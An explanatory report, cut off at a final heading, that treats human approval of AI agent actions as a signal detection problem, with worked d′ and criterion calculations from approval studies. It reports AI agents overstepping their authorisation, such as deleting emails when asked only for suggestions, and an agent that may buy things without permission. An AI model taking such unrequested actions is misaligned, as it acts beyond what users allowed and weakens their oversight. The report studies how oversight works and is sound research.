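# Human approval of AI agent actions as a signal detection problem

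## What is an approval prompt, and why treat it as a detection problem?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, filling in web forms, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for permission. This request is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. The action runs only if the approver approves it.

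Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and the psychology of perception, deals with yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, such as a doctor's reading of a test result or a juror's verdict. It separates how well a person can tell "yes" cases from "no" cases and how readily the person answers "yes". A plain count of correct answers mixes these together. An approver makes the same kind of decision about whether a request is harmful, which here means that the approver should deny it by a standard that a study or an organisation has fixed in advance. A "yes" answer means that the approver judges the request harmful and denies it.

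### What the approver sees, and what an answer does

The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows a typical prompt in which the agent asks to run a program's tests. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a language for typed computer commands), the approver sees a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a question with four possible answers. A plain "Yes" runs the command once. The second option also saves a rule that lets any later command beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt anywhere in the same project, including in future sessions. The third approves the command and switches to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions instead of the person. The last option, "No", denies the command and stops the agent's turn. If the approver attaches a comment, however, the agent receives it as the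 reason for the denial and continues working.

A plain Yes or No applies to one action, while "don't ask again" covers a whole family of future requests. The approver also doesn't see everything the agent does. Claude Code runs commands that it recognises as read-only, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. In its manual mode it asks about commands that it cannot fully parse and about every command longer than 10,000 characters, so the person has to judge some of the text that software finds hardest to analyse.

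Shopping and booking agents work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can operate a web browser on a remote computer and keep working after the user has closed their own. Before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, it asks the user in the chat and waits for them to confirm. Even if the user has allowed it to visit a shop's site, they still have to review the purchase. A user who comes back to the confirmation request after an hour away may not have seen any of the steps that led to it.

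Some harmful actions never reach an approver. Google's browser agent, Gemini in Chrome, is meant to ask before it sends a message or submits a form, and it may leave the last step of a financial transaction to the user. But Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and says the user is responsible for the result. Such a purchase is a failure of the safeguard and gives no evidence about the approver's judgement, because the approver was never asked. The rest of this report covers only actions that do produce a prompt.

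### Four outcomes

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the approver either denies or approves it. That gives four combinations.

| | Approver denies | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Hit: the harmful action does not run | Miss: the harmful action runs |
| **Harmless request** | False alarm: useful work stops or takes a detour | Correct approval: useful work goes on |

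Psychology textbooks call the last of these a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name would be confusing for approval prompts, where "rejecting" an action means denying it.

The table has four cells but only two independent rates. An approver who denies 84% of harmful requests misses the other 16%, and the false alarm rate likewise determines the rate of correct approvals. Both rates are needed to judge an approver. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test in which people see 25 faces they have studied and say whether they saw each one before. Someone who remembers none of the faces could get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time, so the test also needs new faces. A trial that shows approvers only harmful requests has the same defect, because a person who denies everything will pass it. A high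 overall approval rate is not good evidence of carelessness either. A careful person would approve 97% of prompts if nearly all of them were harmless, and someone who had stopped reading might do the same.

### Two overlapping ranges of impressions

Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the approver some impression of danger, from none to overwhelming. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but some seem less dangerous than some harmless ones. For example, a command that deletes a folder looks alarming but may only clear out temporary files, while a command that installs a package with an ordinary-sounding name looks routine but may install malware.

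The problem can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves on a horizontal axis that runs from "looks entirely safe" on the left to "looks very dangerous" on the right. The left-hand curve shows how often harmless requests produce each strength of impression, and the right-hand curve shows the same for harmful ones. A vertical line crosses the axis at some point, and the approver denies every request whose impression falls to the right of it. The share of the harmful curve to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the share to the left is the miss rate. The share of the harmless curve to the right of the line is the false alarm rate.

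If the approver becomes more cautious, the line moves left, and hits and false alarms both increase. Moving the line right reduces both. As long as the curves overlap, no position of the line eliminates both misses and false alarms. That requires the curves to move apart, which happens when the approver gets better evidence or makes better use of the evidence already available.

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which gives that distance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a curve spreads. Response bias is the general tendency to approve or deny. The criterion, c, measures this bias as the line's position relative to the neutral point midway between the curves. A positive c means the line is to the right of neutral, so the approver wants more evidence before denying and leans toward approval. Both d′ and c can be calculated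 from the hit rate and the false alarm rate with short formulas.

In this model, an approver who lets a harmful command through may have read it carefully and found that it looked safe, so a miss need not be a guess or negligence. Wixted stresses that, with errors in general, the observer really did perceive something other than what was there. The model doesn't account for an approver who clicks Yes without looking, so such lapses need separate treatment.

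Whether evidence comes in degrees is also debatable. Some psychologists hold that an observer either detects a signal or detects nothing and guesses. Wixted replies that people can report many levels of confidence, as one would expect if the underlying evidence were graded. That seems right for faces and faint tones but is less clear for approval prompts. If the whole danger of a command comes from one unfamiliar web address, the approver may either notice the address or not, with little in between. The two curves are then a rougher approximation, though still better than percent correct, which has its own hidden assumptions about how people decide.

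### The same score for opposite faults

Take two invented approvers, Ines and Tom. Each answers 200 prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 100 harmless. (Real streams of prompts contain far fewer harmful ones; equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

Ines denies 98 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones, so she gets 148 of 200 right, or 74%. Tom denies 50 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones, so he also gets 148 right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think them equally good and might give them the same training.

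Ines and Tom have the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 2, but different thresholds for denying an action. Ines denies on slight suspicion and blocks half of the useful work, so she needs to raise her threshold, while Tom lets half of the harmful actions run and needs to lower his. Advice to "be more careful" would help Tom and make Ines worse. If both moved to the neutral point, each would get about 85% right without becoming any better at recognising danger.

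Rosa denies 74 of the harmful requests and 26 of the harmless ones, and she also scores 148. Her d′ is only about 1.3, and her threshold is already at the neutral point, so moving it cannot raise her score on this set of prompts. To improve, she needs clearer prompts or more knowledge of what the commands do.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. In the study, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked without help. Three groups saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other readings. The last group got similar tools but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with the group without help, all three groups that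 saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, by between 0.19 and 0.34 standard deviations. The group with tools alone showed no significant shift.

"Same performance" slightly overstates that result. Each person solved only 20 puzzles, ten of them in a training phase, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in accuracy. The task also differed from approving an agent's action, because "yes" meant that a theme was present and no danger was involved. The method still applies to approval prompts. A change in screen design moved people's thresholds, and comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

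### From radar to the oversight of AI

The idea that perception is a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 tried to explain why people lifting two nearly equal weights sometimes find the lighter one heavier. Modern signal detection theory came out of work on radar, where an operator must pick a few real echoes out of random noise. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from World War II radar experts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Much of the development took place in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out there how an ideal signal detector would behave, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their mathematics to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, according to Acoustics Today (2021).

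*A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) analysed how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. Psychologists had by then found that what observers expected, and what they stood to gain or lose by an answer, strongly changed how often they reported a signal. This makes sense if observers are making a decision and can change how much evidence they require before reporting a signal, but it is hard to explain if detection is a fixed property of the eye. David Green and Swets gave the full account in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and medical researchers later adopted the same methods to evaluate diagnostic tests.

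Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. Laws and guidelines in many countries demand effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and they argue that this depends crucially on reliably detecting errors, by which they mean inaccurate or unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can detect errors, and response bias is the overseer's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. They relate both to factors in the task, the system and the person. For an approver, the number of prompts per hour would be a task factor, the prompt's wording and layout would be system factors, and familiarity with command lines would be a personal factor.

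Their argument is conceptual and needs some adjustment for agents. The overseer they describe looks for faults in a system's outputs, whereas an approver judges an action that has not happened yet and has to imagine its effects. One of their points applies directly to agents. There is no obvious answer key for unfairness, so anyone who wants to count hits and misses must first choose a standard of fairness, and the same is true of harm.

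*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later developed the idea into a general framework. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and describes monitoring as a "signal detection task" in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. According to the paper, monitoring can fail because the relevant information is unavailable, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. The first two failures would mainly lower an approver's sensitivity. Misreading could lower it too, but the paper also includes the perceived costs of errors and interventions in this category, and those affect the criterion.

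To intervene, the overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible with acceptable consequences. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), on which this half of the framework builds, likewise lists three conditions besides knowledge of the situation: the power to change the outcome, self-control and the right intentions. Denying a request at an approval prompt takes one keypress, but it can halt an agent in the middle of a job that somebody is waiting for. An approver who is fairly sure that a request is harmful, but approves it to keep the work moving, will produce the same record of hits and false alarms as one who demands strong evidence before denying. Both will have a positive c, and telling them apart requires evidence beyond the record of answers, such as approvers' ratings of how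 dangerous each request looked to them.

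## How are sensitivity and bias calculated from approve and deny decisions?

The hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F, determine d′ and c, as long as both rates include only requests that the approver saw. A function, z, converts each rate into a distance for the calculation.

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.05) about −1.64. The function is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in the statistics language R.

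Now put the harmless and harmful curves on one axis, with zero at the neutral point midway between them and one standard deviation as the unit. The harmless curve peaks at −d′/2 and the harmful curve at +d′/2. The hit rate is the share of the harmful curve to the right of the threshold, c, which means that z(H) = d′/2 − c. For the harmless curve, z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

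d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An older measure of bias, β, is the height of the harmful curve at the approver's threshold divided by the height of the harmless curve there. A β of 3 means that the approver denies only when the impression is at least three times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one (leaving aside how common each is). For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio works out as

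β = exp(d′c)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. At the neutral point β is 1, and values above 1 mean a lean toward approval. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that many researchers now prefer c, partly because a change in d′ moves β even when c stays where it was. At a c of 0.66, for instance, halving d′ from 1.8 to 0.9 takes β from 3.3 to 1.8. β is still the natural measure for working out the best threshold, which a later section does.

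Some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, so readers need to check which sign convention each source uses before comparing published values. Wixted omits it in his worked tables, so a positive c there means a bias toward "yes".

*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same formulas to AI agents' own decisions about whether to act, counting tasks the agent should leave alone as the signal. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was more likely to act, but about as good as the older one at identifying tasks it should leave alone.

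### An experiment with 18 actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission designs in a study of 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to a trip to the airport. The day's task required 11 of the actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. Yan calls these overreach. Here, the overreach actions are the harmful requests and the required actions are the harmless ones.

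Participants did not see these labels, and the consent screen told them there were no right or wrong answers. Someone who approved the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it still counts as having missed a harmful request. The next section discusses whether this labeling is fair.

The 34 people in the per-action group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. For the 44 people in the model-screened group, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action before the study. It passed eight and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The 35 people in the rule-writing group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

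| | Per-action | Model-screened | Rule-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Mean time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Overreach that ran | 40% | 46% | 148 of 245 (60%) |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. Excluding them gives a similar result, but leaves only 16 rule-writers.

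Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still had to decide on most actions when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Before the day began, participants had also answered questions about similar actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that matched an earlier "never" answer. Participants in all three groups reported a strong feeling of control.

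The reason the rule-writers approved more is unclear. They saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so people with firm objections could have been left out of the count. This can't fully explain the difference, because even if every overreach action that never reached a rule-writer counted as a denial, the group would have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the per-action group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already made the important decisions, but the experiment did not test this.

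### Working out d′ and c for the per-action group

The per-action group blocked 59.6% of overreach and completed 94.1% of required actions. H is therefore 0.596, and F is 1 − 0.941 = 0.059. The z-values are 0.24 and −1.56, which give

d′ = 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.8

c = −½(0.24 − 1.56) = 0.66

β = exp(1.8 × 0.66) ≈ 3.3

By these figures, the group could tell overreach from required actions fairly well but leaned clearly toward approval. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, it would have denied about 82% of overreach, but also 18% of required actions instead of 6%.

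One action strongly affects the result. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the hit rate to 68% and d′ to 2.0. With only seven harmful items, d′ depends as much on which items were chosen as on the people judging them.

The averages may also hide differences between people. Ines and Tom, the invented approvers from the previous section, both had a d′ of about 2 but had very different thresholds. Pooling their answers gives a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 26%, for a d′ of 1.29 and a c of zero. Rosa had the same figures, though she was worse than either of them at recognising danger. Pooling therefore made a difference in thresholds look like lower sensitivity. If Yan's participants differed widely in how much evidence they wanted, a typical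 individual's d′ was probably higher than 1.8.

### One person at a time, and rates of 0 or 1

One remedy is to calculate d′ for each person and average the results. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data*, compared this method with pooling to find the conditions under which each is less biased. With few prompts per person, some people may have a false alarm rate of zero, which gives no usable d′ because z(0) is minus infinity. The 34 people in Yan's per-action group denied required actions only 22 times in total, so at least 12 of them had a false alarm rate of zero.

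Researchers deal with this by adjusting the counts or the rates. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of harmful requests and the number of harmless ones. It applies to everyone, including people whose rates were not 0 or 1. An alternative changes only rates of 0 or 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of harmful requests for the hit rate and the number of harmless requests for the false-alarm rate.

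Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear and replacement rules in simulations, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′ and always underestimated it, while the replacement rule could underestimate or overestimate it. For a true d′ of 3 and a false alarm rate of 5%, simulated experiments of 100 trials gave an average estimate of 2.98 with the log-linear rule and 3.12 with the replacement rule. The log-linear rule is still used, for example in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

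No correction can make up for the small number of decisions in a short session. Suppose one of Yan's participants denied four of the seven overreach actions and none of the 11 required ones. The log-linear rule makes the two denial rates 4.5/8 and 0.5/12, so d′ is 1.9. If the same person had also denied one required action by accident, d′ would be 1.3. Someone who got all 18 right would score 3.3, the highest value possible in the experiment. Individual scores this coarse are useful only when pooled across many participants.

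### The model-screened group

People in the model-screened group blocked 53.9% of overreach and completed 96.9% of required actions. For the second calculation, putting H = 0.539 and F = 0.031 into the formulas gives a d′ of 1.96, which would misleadingly make them look like slightly better judges than the per-action group.

But eight of the 11 required actions ran without a prompt, so nobody could have denied them. Across 44 people there were 484 required actions, of which 96.9%, or 469, ran. The 15 that did not run must all be denials of the three required actions that reached the approver: moving a promotional email to Trash, booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Each person saw all three, which makes 132 prompts and a false alarm rate of 15/132, or 11.4%. With that rate, d′ is 0.10 + 1.21 = 1.3, and c is about 0.55.

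It would also be premature to conclude from these figures that the group is clearly worse than the per-action group at telling overreach from required actions, with a similar lean toward approval. The automated check had removed the easy harmless cases, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, and left three required actions that involved spending or deleting. The per-action group's 5.9% is an average over all 11 required actions. If its 22 denials of required actions had all fallen on those three, its false alarm rate on them would have been 22/102, or 21.6%, and its d′ on the ten shared actions only about 1.0. If they had all fallen on the other eight, its d′ on the shared ten would have been higher than 1.8. A fair comparison needs each group's denials on the same ten actions.

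The share of harmful requests also differed between the groups. Seven of the 18 prompts were overreach in the per-action group (39%), compared with seven of ten in the model-screened group (70%). People still approved 46% of the overreach they saw. The 39% and 70% shares are probably far higher than an approver would see in ordinary work.

### Why an approval rate settles nothing

Records of real use often contain only the share of prompts that people approved. Write π for the share of prompts that are harmful. The share an approver denies is then

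πH + (1 − π)F

If the approval rate is 97%, this sum is 0.03. Even if π is known, that is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of H and F satisfy it.

Suppose Lena and Omar each review the same 1,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful, and each approves 970. Lena denies 18 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones, while Omar denies one harmful request and 29 harmless ones.

| | Approval rate | H | F | d′ | c |
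|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 97% | 90% | 1.2% | 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Omar | 97% | 5% | 3.0% | 0.24 | 1.77 |

Lena is an excellent safeguard and Omar is close to useless, even though each denied 30 of the 1,000 requests. Their criteria also differ by more than a standard deviation, so the approval rate determines neither sensitivity nor the criterion. Telling the two reviewers apart requires establishing which of the 1,000 requests were harmful. Checking only the 30 that each person denied would reveal Omar's false alarms but not the 19 harmful actions he approved.

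### ROC curves and confidence ratings

A hit rate and a false alarm rate describe an approver at a single threshold. If the threshold moves while d′ stays at 1.8, both rates rise or fall together. At a c of −0.66, the approver denies 94.1% of harmful requests and 40.5% of harmless ones. At the neutral threshold, where c is 0, the rates are 81.6% and 18.4%, and at a c of 1.5 they are 27.4% and 0.8%. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. More sensitive approvers have curves that bend closer to the top left corner, where an approver would deny every harmful request and approve every harmless one.

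The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity across all approval thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request looks more dangerous to the reviewer than a randomly chosen harmless one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 is perfect. If the perceived danger of harmful and harmless requests follows two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.8 gives an area of about 0.90.

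The curve also shows that a popular shortcut, subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, can give different results for the same ability. In the figures above, the difference falls from 63 points at the neutral threshold to 27 at the strictest, although the approver's ability is unchanged. The shortcut has caused problems in research on reasoning, where people judge whether an argument is logically valid and a believable conclusion tempts them to say yes. For three decades, most theories relied on differences between raw rates to claim that believability changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no such effect in general, although individual differences in reasoning ability mattered. Believable conclusions mainly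 made people more willing to accept an argument, whether or not it was valid.

Drawing the curve requires more than one threshold per person. An experimenter could ask people to be strict in one session and lenient in another, but confidence ratings are quicker. The approver rates each request from 1 (certainly harmless) to 6 (certainly harmful). The analyst first counts every rating of 2 or more as a denial and calculates H and F, then repeats this with 3 or more, and so on up to 6, which gives five points on the curve.

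Stanislaw and Todorov work through invented data for one observer, with 50 signal trials and 25 noise trials:

| Ratings counted as "yes" | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 0.99 (corrected from 1) | 0.68 | 1.86 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 6 only | 0.36 | 0.02 (corrected from 0) | 1.70 |

If the simple model held exactly, d′ would differ between rows only by chance. Here the highest d′ is more than twice the lowest.

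### When the two curves have different widths

The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out. Ratings can be used to test this assumption. Plotting z(H) against z(F) turns the ROC into a straight line, whose slope is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the harmful one. The slope would be 1 if the spreads were equal, but in the invented data it is 1.28, so impressions of harmless requests vary more.

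This difference explains only part of the instability of d′ in Stanislaw and Todorov's example, although they attribute the instability to it. Their fitted line implies that d′ falls steadily from about 1.65 in the top row to 0.95 in the bottom row. The jump back up to 1.70 comes from the correction applied to zero false alarms in 25 trials.

For approval prompts the harmful curve could well be the wider one, since some harmful requests are blatant and others are built to look routine. Let σ be the width of the harmful curve, with the harmless curve's width as the unit. Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, gives the formulas for this case:

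d = σz(H) − z(F)

c = −½[σz(H) + z(F)]

Here d is the distance between the two peaks and c is the threshold's distance from their midpoint. Setting σ to 1 gives the simple versions.

The choice of σ matters little for Yan's per-action group. Its hit rate was near 50%, where z is close to zero, so a σ of 1.5 changes the distance only from 1.8 to 1.9. Comparisons between groups are more at risk of error. If σ is 1.5, the true distance is 2, and an approver moves from the midpoint to a threshold one unit higher, the hit rate falls from 75% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 2%. Under the simple formula, d′ then rises from 1.67 to 2.0, though the approver has only become more reluctant to deny. A new prompt design that only made people more permissive could therefore be reported as improving their judgement.

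One person's yes-or-no answers are not enough to calculate σ, because they give only two rates and there are three unknowns. Lages instead estimates σ from the differences between people. If everyone has the same σ, and sensitivity and criterion vary independently across people, then the variance of z(F) divided by the variance of z(H) is approximately σ². This method would suit approval records, which contain no ratings. But sensitivity and criterion may not be independent, since approvers who know command lines well might both recognise danger better and feel less need to deny. The method also needs a large sample of people.

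It is sometimes safe to assume equal widths. Trippas and colleagues found no systematic asymmetry in the ROCs of their 22 studies, once their model allowed for differences between people, test items and studies. They suspected that pooling the data had distorted the curves in an earlier analysis. Ratings would have to be collected to check whether the same holds for shell commands or payments. An experimenter who wants only sensitivity can remove the threshold from the task by showing two requests side by side and asking which is harmful.

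Lapses distort the results in another way. A group that approved 34.5% of prompts without looking, and judged the rest from a neutral threshold with a d′ of 2.7, would deny 59.6% of harmful requests and 5.9% of harmless ones, the same rates as Yan's per-action group. The formulas would again give a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.66, even though the group had higher sensitivity and no bias on the prompts it read.

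## Who decides which requests are harmful, and can the approver see it?

Every d′ in the previous section depends on a decision about which requests count as harmful. If Yan had counted the call to the airport as harmless, the per-action group's d′ would have risen to 2.0 and its c would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.53, even though the approvers' decisions were the same.

### Damage, task or user

Researchers use at least three standards to decide whether a request is harmful. A request is harmful under the damage standard if the action would destroy data, leak a secret, lose money or do similar damage. It is harmful under the task standard if the action goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not anything bad follows. It is harmful under the user standard if this particular user would not want the action.

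Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give an example of an agent exceeding its task without doing damage. Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already deleted a handful of messages. They were only promotions, so she has lost nothing, but she never gave it permission to delete anything. To study such cases, the researchers wrote 286 tasks and specified for each one what the user asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they did so at similar rates when overstepping caused direct harm (17.9%) and when it did not (20.8%). The tasks put agents under pressure to overstep, so these are not everyday rates, but they suggest that judging requests by damage would let through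 many actions that judging them by the task would catch.

The task standard is hard to apply because users rarely list what is off-limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a test's designers write the permitted scope into the agent's instructions, the agent only has to match its actions against the text. A test of approvers would have the same flaw if it told them the permitted scope. One compromise, used in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), is to ask which changes and side effects a reasonable user would expect from the agent. That paper's rubric also treats an action as authorised if the user asked for it, even if the request was unwise.

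The best evidence for the user standard comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US which personal data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. The researchers had decided beforehand which data each task needed. Participants withheld their social security number in about 46% of the cases where the task required it. These refusals are false alarms by the task standard. But many were probably deliberate, and therefore correct by the user standard, because more than a third of the people who refused had also named finance as an area where privacy worried them.

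| Request | Damage | Task | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete junk mail when the user asked only for suggestions | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful for Emily, perhaps not for others |
| Delete a project's only tests because the user said to | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Send a social security number to a tax service that needs it | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful for someone who would rather type it in |
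| Send the user's passwords to a stranger's server | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

Approvers seem to mix the standards. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 67% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, 69% were less likely to approve deleting files, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, a rule that would apply even when the task required it. An experimenter who scores these people against a single standard will count some of their considered decisions as errors.

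### How far do raters agree?

Raters who use the same categories may still sort the same requests differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and had three language-model personas label each one as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic, and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52.

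κ corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck. Two raters who each call 90% of requests safe will agree on most of them even if they assign the labels at random. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), for instance, a person and a model judge gave the same label to 29 of 32 agent responses, or 90.6%. Chance alone would have produced 37.5%, so κ is 0.531/0.625, or 0.85. This version, Cohen's κ, compares two raters, and Fleiss' κ extends the idea to three or more. Turan's personas got about half of the way from chance to complete agreement.

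The cautious and compliance personas agreed more with each other (κ = 0.71) than either did with the pragmatic persona (κ = 0.42 and 0.47, respectively). The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious persona called 45 safe. In signal detection terms, much of this disagreement looks like a difference in criterion. The raters may have seen the same dangers but set different thresholds for calling an action unsafe. Labellers' response biases therefore become part of the labels treated as correct.

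Turan's conclusion that there is no single correct label for risk goes further than the evidence. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which gave the personas different attitudes to risk. Turan also deliberately chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous ones and 23 disguised attacks. Human raters with written guidelines have agreed more closely. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts reached a κ of 0.82 on which steps of an agent's work were harmful. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three human annotators labeled the safety of actions, agreeing unanimously on 70 of 84 labels and two to one on the other 14. However, that benchmark excluded scenarios in which the user had made no clear request, which must have removed some of the cases most likely to cause disagreement.

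Raters also agree closely when the question is more factual. Yan's three human annotators reached a κ of 0.89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides the user. The items and raters differ across these comparisons, so they are imperfect. They suggest that a good written standard removes much of the disagreement, although agreement can't show that the standard is right.

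### What wrong labels do to d′

An approver who never makes a mistake would deny all 100 harmful requests in a test and approve all 100 harmless ones, so their true d′ is infinite. But if the person who wrote the answer key mislabelled ten requests of each kind, the approver would have a measured hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 10%, and a d′ of 2.56. The same rate of labelling errors would reduce the measured d′ of a more typical approver, with a true d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, to 1.5.

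The distortion is worse when few requests are harmful. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a labeller gets 5% of each kind wrong, the key will list 68 requests as harmful, of which 49 are really harmless. Our faultless approver denies 19 of the 68, for a hit rate of 28%, and one of the 932 requests that the key lists as harmless. With a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 1.8, the approver appears to lean heavily toward approval and to let through nearly three-quarters of harmful requests.

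In these examples the labeller's errors are unrelated to the approver's. When the two make the same errors, the answer key can instead overstate the approver's accuracy. If a disguised command fools both, the key lists it as harmless and the approver gets credit for a correct approval. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found in simulations that an imperfect answer key could push measured accuracy well below or well above the truth, depending on the kind of errors in the key. One widely recommended score was high for a classifier that did no better than chance. Turan's own reference labels are one author's judgements, so an approver who thinks like that author will look better against them than an equally perceptive approver who thinks differently.

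### Does the theory need an objective truth?

Signal detection theory can apply even if nobody can say objectively which requests are harmful, because its formulas need only a set of labels. Once requests are labelled harmful or harmless by a chosen standard, d′ measures how well an approver's answers separate the two groups. The same holds for unfairness, as Langer and colleagues argue.

In the vision study *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes*, people traced the contours they saw in photographs, then traced them again with visual noise added. The signal was defined as present wherever a person had drawn a contour in the clear picture, whether or not the image contained a physical edge there. An experimenter could do the same with approval prompts. Each participant would first judge the requests slowly, with every script open and every effect explained, and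 later answer the bare prompts. The resulting d′ would measure how well participants could use the bare prompts to distinguish the requests they had judged harmful from the rest.

This method misses any mistake that a person makes both times. Someone who doesn't know that the `curl` command can upload files, for example, will repeat the same error and still score well. The damage standard is therefore better for testing a company's defences against theft. Because the choice of standard affects the score, a d′ means little unless the study states which one it used. A study can also score the same answers against two standards and publish both results without recruiting more participants.

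### A game with 409,000 decisions

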